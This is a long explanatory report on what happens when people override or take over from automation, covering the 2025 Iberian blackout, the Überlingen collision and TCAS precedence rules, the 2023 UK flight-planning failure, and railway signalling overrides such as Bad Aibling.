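At 12:32:00, voltage across the transmission network began to rise at a nearly constant rate. At the Olmedilla substation it went from 413 to 428 kilovolts in 57 seconds. Renewable plants were reducing their output to meet new schedules, and small solar installations were disconnecting, which reduced the load on the lines. Conventional power plants also absorbed less reactive power than Red Eléctrica expected. Some of the schedule changes were probably the export cuts still taking effect, since Red Eléctrica mentions an ongoing reduction in scheduled exports at this point.

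At 12:32:57, a transformer in Granada disconnected. It had been delivering 355 megawatts from renewable plants that were also absorbing 165 Mvar of reactive power. The voltage on the transmission side was 417.9 kilovolts, within the permitted range, but the voltage on the plants' side was too high. Losing the absorption pushed up the voltage elsewhere. About 19 seconds later, plants in Badajoz delivering 727 megawatts disconnected, and roughly a second after that, another 928 megawatts of generation disconnected across five provinces.

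Each protective relay worked as its owner had set it, disconnecting the plant to protect it from high voltage. But each disconnection removed some of the reactive power absorption that all the plants relied on, which raised the voltage at the others. By 12:33:18, the voltage at one plant had reached 443.8 kilovolts, above what Spanish rules require plants to withstand.

No generators in Portugal had disconnected before 12:33:18, but Portugal lost power with Spain. The Iberian grid lost synchronization with the rest of Europe at 12:33:19, and the alternating-current lines to France disconnected two seconds later. The direct-current link kept exporting 1,000 megawatts from the collapsing grid until 12:33:24.

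### How much did the measures contribute?

ENTSO-E's panel concluded that the measures damped the oscillations and naturally raised the voltage, though the voltage stayed within its operating range. The panel found no single root cause. It treats the lighter loading of the lines as one of many factors, including weak voltage control by conventional plants, the fixed power factor of renewables, manually switched reactors and badly chosen protection settings.

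The readings support the panel on the operating range. *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, in Modern Power Systems, reports that the voltage was below 420 kilovolts at 12:32:00, which would have been acceptable even under Portugal's stricter limit. But as in Germany in 2006, acceptable readings did not show whether the grid could withstand the next loss. Spanish voltages had risen from close to the nominal 400 kilovolts at noon to between 410 and 420 by 12:30, so the grid had lost 10 to 20 kilovolts of margin, although the measures were not the only reason. Spain allows up to 435 kilovolts at times and requires plants to tolerate 440 for an hour, which leaves little room between the highest permitted voltage and one at which plants may start to disconnect.

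The two main Spanish accounts disagree about whether voltage was rising or falling at 12:30. The government committee says it was falling after a peak a few minutes earlier, while Red Eléctrica says it was still trending upward. If the committee is right, the reactors had begun to offset the measures' effect on voltage, and something new started at 12:32. Red Eléctrica's account suggests instead that the last-minute rise continued the earlier trend. In either case, the rise started from a higher voltage than it would have without the measures.

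EPRI doubts that the measures damped the oscillations well. It estimated damping ratios of 1 percent or less around 11:02, 11:23, 12:04 and 12:19. These estimates are weak evidence because they come from periods when the grid was oscillating, and a forced oscillation appears undamped whatever the state of the grid. EPRI writes that it lacked the data to track how each action affected damping.

Its other, stronger objection is that the oscillations kept coming back, so the measures had treated only the symptoms. If a faulty solar plant was driving the 0.63-hertz oscillation, reconnecting lines could not remove the source. Red Eléctrica describes its measures as effective every time, but it also writes that the forced oscillation stopped once the plant had stabilised. The case for the measures is better for the 0.2-hertz oscillation, which involved the whole continent and which operators had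 designed the protocol to handle.

The change in the link's mode probably did little to cause the blackout. Red Eléctrica's *Incidente 28 abril 2025* (2025) reports a simulation of the cascade with the link in its automatic, line-imitating mode. More than 12,000 megawatts of generation still disconnected within five seconds, and the grid still collapsed. Even in that mode, the link would have switched itself to fixed power after three seconds. Red Eléctrica was testing its own decision, but the result is plausible because the cascade spread through high voltage in the south-west, and the link is at the other end of the country. The simulation did not test the effects of the reconnected lines or the export cuts, which are the more likely contributors.

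In another simulation, Red Eléctrica assumed that conventional plants had met their voltage-control obligations. The simulated grid lost only the plants that disconnected improperly, and Spain stayed connected to Europe. If this is correct, the measures used to calm the oscillations were not enough on their own to cause the blackout. They may still have contributed, since a grid with two safeguards can fail only when it loses both.

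Doing nothing would also have been risky. According to Maio, damping turned negative around 12:19, meaning the swings were growing. One control centre warned Red Eléctrica that a nuclear plant was oscillating heavily and might disconnect.

Red Eléctrica may have had other ways to calm the grid. It looked for more conventional generation in the south, but the gas plant it chose needed an hour and a half to start. EPRI asks why nobody brought back hydroelectric plants, which start quickly. Many large ones have both automatic voltage control and stabilisers, devices that adjust a generator to counteract oscillations, so they might have damped the oscillations without raising the voltage. Several of these plants had stopped that morning because of market prices. It is unclear whether Red Eléctrica tried to restart them. In recorded calls, its operators mentioned the shortage of voltage control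 in the south and cited the market's price order as an obstacle to getting more plants running. E.ON's dispatchers in 2006 had also worked under rules that put cheaper measures first.

### Who blames whom

The published studies mostly come from organisations with something at stake. Red Eléctrica blames power plants that failed to absorb enough reactive power or disconnected too early. Flin (2025), in *Spanish government reports on cause of Iberian blackout*, reports that the government mainly blamed Red Eléctrica for failing to plan an adequate mix of plants and maintain the voltage, and also blamed older plants for poor voltage control. The government also had a stake, since its 2014 decree set the fixed power factor for renewables.

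Iberdrola and Endesa, two large Spanish electricity companies, paid for EPRI's review and supplied much of its data. They also gave non-public data to Rouco, Lobato and Echavarren for a study at Comillas university in Madrid. EPRI says in a disclaimer that the review does not assign blame, but most of its criticism concerns the grid operator, Red Eléctrica. According to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), the president of the large utilities' association blamed Red Eléctrica again in June 2026. On the day of the blackout, the operator had run the grid with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation (large machines turning in step with the grid).

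ENTSO-E's panel is the most balanced of the groups. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (ENTSO-E, 2026) lists the panel's 49 members, including one from Red Eléctrica and three from the Spanish regulator, CNMC. Experts from unaffected grid operators in Austria and Hungary led the panel, but many of its members also came from grid operators, and it had to work with data from the companies involved. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports significant difficulties in getting good data from several Spanish distribution and generation companies.

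### Automatic load shedding may have raised the voltage too

Load shedding, which had saved western Europe's grid in 2006, worked largely as designed in 2025 and may have made matters worse. As generators disconnected and the frequency fell, relays began cutting off consumption. At 49.5 hertz, they disconnected about 2,000 megawatts of pumping stations that were storing water for hydroelectric plants. They then cut off ordinary customers in six steps between 49 and 48 hertz.

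Disconnecting customers helps the frequency recover, but it also reduces the load on the lines and stops any absorption of reactive power by those customers. Red Eléctrica concluded that load shedding raised the voltage and spread the problem into the north. EPRI warns that load-shedding schemes can speed up a collapse on a grid with weak voltage control. The relays first acted at about 12:33:20, some two seconds after the voltage had passed the level that plants must tolerate, so load shedding did not start the cascade. But the scheme responded only to frequency, so it could correct a power shortage while adding to the overvoltage, just as an operator who watches only one quantity can move harm elsewhere.

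### Automating the reactors

ENTSO-E's panel recommended that operators automate the switching of reactive power equipment. According to Enlit, the panel found that substantial reactor capacity was available but unused while the voltage rose. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's conclusion that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds, when only devices that respond continuously could have limited the rise. Automatically switched reactors would probably have been most useful earlier, between 12:32:00 and the first large disconnection.

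Other countries already use automatic switching. EPRI reports that RTE, the French grid operator, uses it on about half of its comparable equipment. In Sweden in 2022, a fault lasting seven seconds led 35 devices to switch automatically in quick succession. The voltage briefly went too low and then too high, but the scheme helped prevent a collapse.

By late 2026, Spain had made clearer progress with generators than with reactors, and it is unclear how many reactors, if any, now switch automatically. Red Eléctrica has begun authorising renewable plants to control voltage (Bialek, 2026). Acosta (2026), in *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón*, reports that it had enabled 15 of a possible 32.5 gigawatts by the end of October 2026, including 5 gigawatts in the previous three months. Spain has also added STATCOMs, which absorb or produce reactive power almost instantly.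 Only one was working on the day of the blackout. Maio lists a second, commissioned afterwards at Tabernas in the south, and two more planned for 2025.

In the meantime, Red Eléctrica has run more gas plants to keep the voltage steady. This has cost wind and solar producers 120 million euros, according to Economía Digital's *El mecanismo antiapagón de Red Eléctrica le cuesta 120 millones a las renovables* (2026). Acosta reports that CNMC has since seen this use of gas plants decline. CNMC reprimanded Red Eléctrica in October 2026 for poor coordination, but *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures following 2025 nationwide blackout* (González, 2026) reports that the regulator's main concern was how the company restored supply after the collapse.

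## What happens in air traffic when people act against the automation or take over from it?

On the night of 1 July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The cargo crew were descending, as their collision-avoidance system had instructed. The passenger jet's system had instructed its crew to climb, but they followed a ground controller's order to descend. Their descent was an override, unlike most of the actions behind the European blackouts.

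In August 2023, the UK's flight-planning software failed and stopped itself without anyone overriding it. Staff then had to do its work by hand at less than a tenth of the usual rate.

### How two aircraft agree on opposite manoeuvres

An airliner's Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) works independently of controllers on the ground. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to work out their distance, altitude and speed of approach. It then estimates the time left before the closest approach, called tau, which is roughly

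τ = distance / closing speed

*Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the Überlingen collision, gives the alert thresholds for aircraft above 20,000 feet. When τ falls below 48 seconds, the crew gets a traffic advisory, which only prompts them to look for the other aircraft. At 35 seconds, the unit issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The two aircraft at Überlingen covered the last 12 nautical miles between them in a minute, a closing speed of about 720 knots. Their crews received resolution advisories 36 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were 7.1 nautical miles apart.

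The two units coordinate their directions by radio, without the pilots' involvement. Each unit first checks whether the other has already sent a message about its choice. If so, it takes the opposite direction. If not, it picks the direction that should leave more room and sends a message that rules out that direction for the other aircraft. Occasionally both units pick the same direction at the same moment. The unit with the higher transponder address then switches, and because every address is unique, only one does.

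The advisories are safe only if both crews follow them. In its training guidance, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, expected pilots to respond within five seconds and to change their vertical speed at about a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. An aircraft flown this way is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute about eight seconds after the advisory, and has moved about 700 feet by the time the two aircraft meet. They pass 1,400 feet apart if both crews obey, and 700 feet apart if one stays level. Doing the opposite of an advisory is much worse than ignoring it, because if one crew does so at the same rate, the two aircraft are still at the same altitude when they meet.

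### Überlingen, second by second

The cargo aircraft, a Boeing 757, was flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. The passenger aircraft, a Tupolev 154, was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board. Both were at 36,000 feet on crossing courses, in a part of German airspace controlled by the Zurich centre.

A controller was working alone in Zurich while a colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone system and the visual conflict alert on the radar screen. The controller was also handling a late arrival at Friedrichshafen airport and had to move back and forth between two screens about ten feet apart.

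The timeline below comes mainly from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency. Times are in UTC, two hours behind local time.

| Time | Tupolev | Boeing | Zurich controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory | |
| 21:34:49 | | | Tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic |
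| 21:34:56 | Pilot begins to descend; TCAS advisory to climb | TCAS advisory to descend | |
| 21:34:58 | | Pilot disconnects the autopilot and begins to descend | |
| 21:34:59 | Copilot points out the climb advisory; instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down | | |
| 21:35:02 | Pilot pulls back, and the descent stops steepening | | |
| 21:35:03 | | | Repeats the order to descend |
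| 21:35:05 | Pilot pushes forward again; descent exceeds 2,000 feet per minute | | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS advisory to descend faster | |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports a TCAS descent by radio | Busy at the other screen |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advisory to climb faster | | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

The controller's order to descend reached the Tupolev seven seconds before the TCAS advisory to climb. The pilot was already pushing the controls forward when the advisory came, so obeying it meant reversing an action that had just begun. The copilot mentioned the climb advisory twice, but had no official function on this flight and was sitting behind the two pilots at the controls. The crew may have been reconsidering when the pilot pulled back on the controls at 21:35:02, but the controller repeated the order to descend a second later.

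The controller then told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was at their two o'clock, ahead and to the right. It was on their left, where their own display showed it. In the dark, about 20 seconds before the collision, this could only have added to the confusion and may have made them wonder whether there was a third aircraft.

Either plan would probably have prevented the collision if everyone had followed it. The Tupolev lost about 1,100 feet before the impact, so the controller's order would have taken it well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. But BFU found that the order came too late to guarantee the prescribed separation. If the Tupolev had stayed level instead, a rough calculation from the Boeing's recorded descent suggests the Boeing would have passed about 650 feet below it, even without the later advisory to descend faster.

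Even the crew that followed the advisory responded more gently than the training guidance assumed. The Boeing took about 14 seconds from the advisory to reach 1,500 feet per minute, compared with about eight seconds by ICAO's figures.

### What the controller could not see

TCAS advisories did not appear on the Zurich controller's screen, so the controller could learn of one only if a pilot reported it by radio. The Boeing's crew did so 23 seconds after receiving theirs and 13 seconds before the collision, but the controller was dealing with the Friedrichshafen arrival. The Tupolev's crew acknowledged the controller's order to descend but never reported their TCAS advisory to climb, so the controller had every reason to think the conflict was over. BFU recommended in 2004 that aircraft transmit advisories to controllers, according to Johnson's *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report*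 (2004).

ICAO already told controllers not to redirect an aircraft that was following an advisory, but this applied only once the pilot had reported the manoeuvre. A controller in Karlsruhe, Germany, saw a conflict alert and tried three times to phone Zurich without success. The controller did not broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency because regulations required controllers to coordinate with the responsible centre before acting outside their own area.

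Johnson, an accident analyst at the University of Glasgow, thinks BFU paid too little attention to how the maintenance work was planned. His review also found that the Swiss organisations had missed chances to learn from two earlier near misses that resembled the events before the collision. Skyguide, which ran the Zurich centre, accepted that it had not been handling its controller training and safety management properly, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

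### Rules that pointed both ways

In 2002, a pilot who looked up what to do when TCAS and a controller disagreed could have found several answers:

- ICAO's operating procedures described TCAS as an aid and left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority".
- ICAO's technical guidance told pilots to avoid manoeuvring against an advisory, particularly when both aircraft had TCAS.
- Training guidance from Europe's joint aviation authorities, issued in 1998, told pilots to follow the advisory if it conflicted with the controller.
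- The TCAS manufacturer's guide, published in both English and Russian, called the system a backup to air traffic control. A later chapter told pilots to follow an advisory even when it was inconsistent with a controller's clearance.
- The Tupolev's flight manual ranked looking outside and obeying controllers as the most important means of avoiding a collision. It described TCAS as an additional instrument.

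The Boeing's operator based its manual on a US circular instructing pilots to follow advisories with few exceptions. Investigators concluded that each crew had acted in line with its training, according to the FAA. The BFU named the Tupolev crew's descent against the advisory as an immediate cause and the contradictory rules as a systemic one. That seems fair, because the Tupolev crew had access to guidance that would have saved them, but their aircraft's manual gave them a reason to trust the controller.

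### The warning from Japan

Seventeen months earlier, two Japan Airlines aircraft had almost collided in the same way. On 31 January 2001, a controller cleared a climbing Boeing 747 to 39,000 feet across the path of a DC-10 cruising at 37,000. The aircraft were about ten miles apart when the controller noticed the conflict. The controller told the 747 to descend just as TCAS advised the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022), in the ACAS II Bulletin of the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, reports that investigators could hear the climb advisory in the background as the 747's pilot read back the order to descend.

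The pilot could see the DC-10's vapour trail and judged that descending would work. He also believed the controller had taken the DC-10 into account. But according to Aviation Safety Network, the controller had given the wrong flight numbers when asking the pilots to change course. If the order to descend had gone to the DC-10, it would have matched the TCAS advisory.

The two aircraft, carrying 677 people in total, descended towards each other in excellent visibility, with each crew watching the other aircraft. At the last moment, the DC-10's pilots pulled up and the 747's crew descended more steeply. The 747 passed underneath with an estimated 130 feet between them, although Fullbrook (2002) gives the distance as 10 metres, or 33 feet. The violent manoeuvres injured 100 people on the 747, nine seriously.

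Investigators calculated that if the 747 had followed its advisory, it would have been at 37,800 feet at the closest point, well above the descending DC-10. They also observed that pilots can't reliably judge the movement of another aircraft at high speed and altitude until it is very close. The 747's pilot made the wrong choice despite having better information than the Tupolev's crew later had.

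An interim report in June 2001 had already identified the manoeuvre against TCAS as a cause, according to The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001). The interim report also called for a study of how pilots react to collision warnings. The Japanese investigators asked ICAO to give TCAS precedence when they released their final findings in 2002, after the Tupolev crash.

### The precedence rule

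In 2003, ICAO changed its procedures so that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. BFU had asked for such a change in October 2002, three months after the collision. In May 2004, it asked ICAO for further clarification and recommended rewording the manufacturer's guide and adding simulator exercises with TCAS to Russian pilots' training.

A near miss in July 2005, again under Zurich's control, showed how the rule could work. The Swiss Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Final Report No. 1918* describes how controllers in two adjacent sectors gave conflicting clearances to a Boeing 737 and a small Cessna jet. The 737's crew reported that they were descending on a TCAS advisory. Their controller saw both aircraft descending at about the same altitude and told the 737 to climb, despite knowing that procedure forbade this. The report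 calls the instruction a reflex action. The altitudes on the radar display were also out of date, because it refreshed only every 12 seconds.

The 737's crew replied that they were following TCAS and continued to descend. The Cessna crossed one nautical mile ahead of them and 700 feet above. This single case is weak evidence of how often crews obey the rule, but here it was enough that the rule gave the crew a clear reason to ignore the controller's mistake.

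The Cessna's crew told their own controller that they had an advisory, but not which direction it required. Designers could also build precedence rules and announced intentions into AI agents, but both depend on people and machines receiving enough information to act on them.

### Reversing an advisory

Engineers also changed the software, because a rule cannot help once a crew has broken it. The 747 over Japan had TCAS version 6.04a, which could not reverse an advisory in that situation. Both aircraft at Überlingen had version 7, but until they collided, the recorded advisories remained for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

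Version 7.1, which is now mandatory in Europe, monitors whether aircraft are following their advisories. If one crew is flying against its advisory and the two aircraft are still converging, the system can reverse the instruction to the crew that is complying. It also changes the other aircraft's advisory to match what that aircraft is already doing. A reversal at Überlingen would have instructed the Boeing's crew to climb while the Tupolev continued down.

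Reversal is risky because a crew that has been disobeying its advisory may start to comply just as the system reverses it. The Tupolev's pilot pulled back briefly six seconds after the first advisory, and again just before the impact. Reversal also takes time, since the aircraft that followed its advisory has to stop descending before it can climb. Reversal is a useful backup, but it is much safer for a crew to follow its first advisory.

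### Why pilots keep some discretion

Pilots may still decline an advisory if following it would clearly endanger the aircraft. This exception makes sense because TCAS detects only aircraft with working transponders, does not account for storms, and may call for a manoeuvre that an aircraft with a failed engine cannot safely perform. Without the exception, an error in the system's data could force a crew to fly into danger they could plainly see.

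Pilots can misjudge when an exception applies. The 747's pilot over Japan used his judgement in good faith, with the other aircraft in view. German guidance from 2000 addressed this problem by allowing pilots who could see the other aircraft to decide not to change course, but forbidding them to manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. This rule fits how the coordinated manoeuvre works, since a crew that stays level loses half the separation and a crew that goes the wrong way can lose all of it.

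The ACAS II Bulletin is stricter and tells pilots to follow the advisory even if they believe they can see the conflicting aircraft. Pilots judge distances badly at altitude, so a narrow exception for clear danger seems better than a general right to choose whether to follow the advisory.

### Processing flight plans by hand in 2023

Controllers need to know where each aircraft is going before it reaches them. In the UK, software run by NATS, the country's main air traffic control company, extracts this information from flight plans and sends it to controllers' screens. At 08:32 on 28 August 2023, a busy public holiday, the software received a plan it could not process, for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

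The software searched for the point where the flight would leave UK airspace and selected a waypoint coded DVL, for Deauville in France. The airline's original plan also contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software therefore calculated that the aircraft would leave the UK before entering it, treated the data as corrupt and stopped. The backup, running the same software, processed the same plan and stopped too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

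After the software failed, staff began entering flight data by hand. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written by a panel that the UK's aviation regulator appointed, reports that the system normally processes about 800 plans an hour at busy times, compared with about 60 by hand. There were seven terminals for manual entry, each handling a plan roughly every seven minutes. Staff had not chosen to override the software, but anyone who deliberately switched it off would have had the same seven terminals.

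The system held four hours of stored plans, which gave staff some time, but the data became less accurate as aircraft changed their routes, altitudes and speeds. Staff had to spend most of their effort updating the data for flights already in the air. Airlines tend to change more plans during a disruption, so the manual workload rises when there is least capacity to handle it.

NATS therefore had to limit the traffic. From 11:00 it allowed 360 flights an hour into UK airspace, about three-quarters of the expected demand. It reduced the limit to 60 at 12:30 and to 30 at 13:00. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, and the software then worked through the next four hours of flight plans in about nine minutes. At the manual rate, four hours of plans from a busy period would have taken more than two days. NATS lifted the last restrictions at 18:03.

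### Where the delay went

The restrictions held aircraft on the ground, so they could not affect flights already in the air, and they applied only to departures from 44 European states. NATS estimated that airlines cancelled only around 4 percent of transatlantic flights, while total traffic in UK airspace was about a quarter below forecast, at 5,592 flights instead of 7,536. Most of the burden therefore fell on people still waiting at European airports. DW reported that one traveller in Budapest had been told to expect a wait of 8 to 12 hours.

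NATS counted 575 flights that its restrictions had delayed, by an average of almost two hours. That figure excludes cancellations and later delays caused by aircraft and crews being in the wrong place. The independent review panel estimated that more than 700,000 passengers were affected. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, 95,000 were delayed by more than three hours, and at least 300,000 had shorter delays. Some did not complete their journeys until the following weekend. The panel put the total cost at between £75 million and £100 million.

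NATS reported no air traffic control safety incidents during the failure. Stopping the software caused considerable disruption for passengers, but it was safe with respect to collisions because controllers could keep the remaining traffic apart while other aircraft waited on the ground.

Airlines complained that they learned of the problem too late. NATS first formally contacted Eurocontrol at 10:43, more than two hours after the failure, and some smaller airports found out from the media. NATS worried that early warnings could cause unnecessary disruption if engineers then fixed the fault quickly. Airlines and airports told the panel they would still rather have the warning.

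### More staff or better software?

The panel asked whether NATS could keep enough people ready to replace the software. NATS calculated that reaching 80 percent of automatic capacity would take about 200 extra staff, costing £10.75 million a year, and that more manual entry would cause more errors. The disruption cost as much as seven to nine years of those wages, so on cost alone, not hiring them makes sense only if such failures are rare. The panel accepted NATS's view on grounds of safety and cost, but asked it to look for smaller improvements to its contingency arrangements.

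Faster repair would have helped more. The engineer qualified to restart the hardware was on call at home and reached the site more than three hours after the failure. Restarting did not work because the faulty plan stayed at the front of the queue, and the connected system sent it again each time the software came back. NATS did not contact the manufacturer for four hours. The manufacturer then took about 30 minutes to identify a solution, which was to move that plan out of the way.

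The panel thought the software should have been able to set the plan aside for staff to handle and keep processing the rest automatically. In June 2024, NATS found that the original 2018 version would have done this. When the manufacturer rewrote the software in 2021, it left out the check that would have sent the plan to staff. NATS had not known the check existed.

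## What happens on the railway when signallers override automatic routing and signals?

The harm an override can do depends mostly on which layer of automation it bypasses. A signaller who overrules the software that decides the order of trains usually risks only delay, though the delay can spread to trains far from the original problem. Sending a train past a signal that the safety equipment is holding at red can cause a collision, as it did near Bad Aibling in southern Germany in 2016, when two passenger trains met head-on and 12 people died.

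### Three layers of automation

The oldest layer is the interlocking, which prevents signallers from setting conflicting routes. When a signaller asks for a route, the interlocking moves the points (the movable rails that steer a train onto one track or another), locks them, and only then lets the signal turn green. If another train already has a route over the same track, the signal stays red. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson note in *Impact of Automation* that Britain has had mechanical interlockings since the 1800s and that modern computer versions do the same job.

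British signalling centres have used automatic route setting since the late 1980s. The software uses the timetable and the positions and delays of trains to choose which train should go first when their paths conflict. A signaller supervises it on screen. The software can set only routes that the interlocking permits, so a poor choice can delay trains but should not cause a collision.

Britain has two main train protection systems, which act on the train itself. The Automatic Warning System (AWS) alerts drivers to signals that require them to slow down or stop, and brakes the train if they do not acknowledge the warning in time. The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) brakes a train that passes a red signal or approaches one too fast, if the signal is fitted with TPWS. After either system brakes a train, the driver must stop and contact the signaller, according to Britain's Rail Accident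 Investigation Branch (RAIB, 2023).

| Override | Layer bypassed | What still protects the trains |
|---|---|---|
| Signaller sets a route before the software does, or blocks the software from using a signal | Automatic route setting | Interlocking and train protection |
| Signaller authorises a train to pass a red signal | Interlocking, and train protection at that signal | The signaller's checks and the driver's caution |
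| Driver resets train protection after it has braked the train, and carries on | Train protection | The next signals, and the signaller if they notice in time |

### How holding one train delays others

Suppose a northern and a southern line merge at a junction, and trains must pass it at least three minutes apart. The timetable has a train every four minutes, alternating between the two lines, which leaves one spare minute in each gap. The first northern train, N1, reaches the junction five minutes late, at 08:05. The software would let the first southern train, S1, go on time. The signaller overrides it and holds S1 until N1 has passed.

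| Train | Due at junction | If S1 goes first | If S1 waits for N1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 08:00 | 08:07 (7 late) | 08:05 (5 late) |
| S1 | 08:04 | 08:04 (on time) | 08:08 (4 late) |
| N2 | 08:08 | 08:10 (2 late) | 08:11 (3 late) |
| S2 | 08:12 | 08:13 (1 late) | 08:14 (2 late) |
| N3 | 08:16 | 08:16 (on time) | 08:17 (1 late) |
| S3 | 08:20 | 08:20 (on time) | 08:20 (on time) |
| Total delay | | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |

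Holding S1 saves N1 two minutes but delays four other trains by a total of seven minutes. The delay disappears by S3 because each gap between trains absorbs one minute of it. If trains were due every three minutes, the gaps would absorb none of the delay, and every train behind N1 would run five minutes late until there was a break in the timetable.

S1 also carries its four-minute delay beyond the junction. If it is due to meet a train coming the other way on a single-track line, that train has to wait, although it never used the junction.

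The signaller may still be right to hold S1. If S1 stops at every station and N1 does not, N1 could get stuck behind it. If that delayed N1 by another ten minutes, letting S1 go first would cause 20 minutes of delay in total, and holding S1 would be the better choice. Balfe and her colleagues note that signallers cannot rely on the software during disruption, because its algorithms do not cover every circumstance or later changes to the timetable.

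### An experiment with three levels of automation

Balfe and colleagues tested how well signallers perform with different amounts of automation. Six experienced signallers from a large London signal box each worked the same half-hour of traffic three times on a training simulator. In one run they had automatic route setting. In another they had only auto-routes, which send every arriving train along a fixed path until the signaller cancels it. In a third they set every route by hand. The order of the runs varied. Halfway through each run, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station.

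The signallers rated their workload every two minutes on a nine-point scale, and the simulator scored each run against the timetable.

| | Automatic route setting | Auto-routes | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average timetable score | 84.8% | 81.8% | 75.2% |
| Workload before the closure | 1.8 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Workload after the closure | 3.7 | 4.4 | 5.5 |

Signallers scored significantly better with auto-routes and with automatic route setting than with manual control. The difference between the two automated modes was not significant, and two of the six signallers did better with auto-routes. Scores varied least among signallers when they used automatic route setting.

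Workload was lowest throughout with automatic route setting, but it rose the most when the platform closed, by almost two points compared with about one in the other modes. The researchers suggest signallers had to get back into the task and work out what was happening, which fits Bainbridge's argument about people who have been watching automation instead of operating by hand.

The signallers could usually intervene without switching the software off. They often used reminders, on-screen markers that stop anyone from setting a route over a piece of track. Reminders are mainly a safety device, but signallers also use them to stop the software from sending a train they want to hold. In the experiment, signallers spent several times longer placing reminders when automatic route setting was on. The software meanwhile continued to route trains elsewhere in the area, so an override limited to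 one signal or platform keeps most of the automation's benefit.

The experiment had only six participants and 15 minutes of disruption per run, so it could easily have missed problems that take hours to develop. It also scored each run only as a whole, so it cannot show how well signallers did after the closure, which trains lost time, or whether one signaller's choice delayed trains in the next area.

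### Who intervenes, and why

The experiment could not show how often signallers overrule the software in normal work. Balfe (2010), in *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems*, also observed signallers on duty and found a link between how often they intervened and how much they trusted the software. The study included 24 sessions with 21 signallers at eight workstations in four British signalling centres. A researcher noted each signaller's activity every five seconds from 16:30 to 18:00. All the signallers had used automatic route setting for at least five years.

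On average, signallers spent 48 percent of the time monitoring and 9 percent intervening, though the share spent intervening ranged from 1 to 19 percent. For 22 percent of the time they were not doing anything related to signalling. One signaller chose not to use the software at all.

Afterwards, the signallers rated 19 statements about the software. All agreed it performed well in normal conditions, but they strongly disagreed that it coped well with disruption. The researchers compared signallers who had intervened more than colleagues at the same workstation with those who had intervened less. Their answers differed significantly on seven statements. Signallers who intervened less were more likely to say they trusted the software, understood how it worked and knew why it made its decisions. The two groups did not differ significantly in how competent they thought the software was.

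Chance alone would produce about one significant difference across 19 statements, so the seven found probably reflect something real. But the comparison involved only 13 people, and it doesn't show whether distrust leads to intervention. Signallers who distrust the software may intervene more, or those who have seen it make more mistakes may have learned both to distrust it and to intervene. Personal style doesn't fully explain the differences either, since one signaller intervened far more on one day than on another at the same workstation, with trains running smoothly both times.

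The software does not show which route it will set next. A signaller who cannot predict the next route may step in early to be safe, even when the software was about to set the right one. Balfe recommended better feedback and better ways to direct the software. The observations did not record whether each intervention helped or how much delay it caused or prevented.

### Bad Aibling: a correct red signal mistaken for a fault

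At Bad Aibling, the dispatcher, the German equivalent of a signaller, overrode the interlocking, as there was no automatic route setting. Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung's *Zugkollision, 09.02.2016, Bad Aibling* (2018), the official German investigation, reconstructs the collision. The same dispatcher controlled Bad Aibling, Kolbermoor and a third station. A single track connects Bad Aibling and Kolbermoor, and an eastbound and a westbound train were due to pass each other at Kolbermoor. The eastbound train was about four minutes late.

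The dispatcher had been playing an online game on a phone, which the rules prohibited. By 06:39, the dispatcher had set the westbound train's route out of Kolbermoor, apparently believing that the trains would pass at Bad Aibling. The dispatcher then realised that they should pass at Kolbermoor, but forgot about the route already set there and tried to send the eastbound train out of Bad Aibling. The interlocking kept that train's signal red because the westbound train already had a route over the single track.

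The dispatcher took this for a technical fault and twice used the substitute signal, a set of lights that authorises a driver to pass a red or faulty signal. The first use was at the station exit and the second was at another signal further along the line. The westbound train left Kolbermoor on a green signal at 06:45, exactly on time.

The dispatcher noticed the mistake and made an emergency call at 06:46:20, but pressed the button that reaches trackside workers and neighbouring dispatchers, not train drivers. The trains collided about 40 seconds later. Investigators concluded that a call to the drivers could have prevented the collision.

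The control panel made the mistake easier. On the line towards the third station, a yellow strip lit up along the track whenever a train had a route, but on the line to Kolbermoor the strip stayed dark. Near the controls for the eastbound train, only a small lamp showed that the line was locked, and it did not show in which direction. A 1984 instruction had called for direction indicators on lines like this one, but older installations only had to add them as budgets allowed. The rulebook also left out the obvious first step of finding out why a signal would not clear before treating it as faulty.

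*Das Ersatzsignal* (Pachl, 2018) describes the substitute signal as a way to let a train run while bypassing every technical safeguard. According to the Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung, only Germany and Austria let dispatchers use such a signal without extra restrictions, such as requiring the driver to go slowly enough to stop for any obstacle in sight. In this case, the rules did require the dispatcher to order the driver to go that slowly, because nobody had confirmed that the line was clear, but the dispatcher did not give the order.

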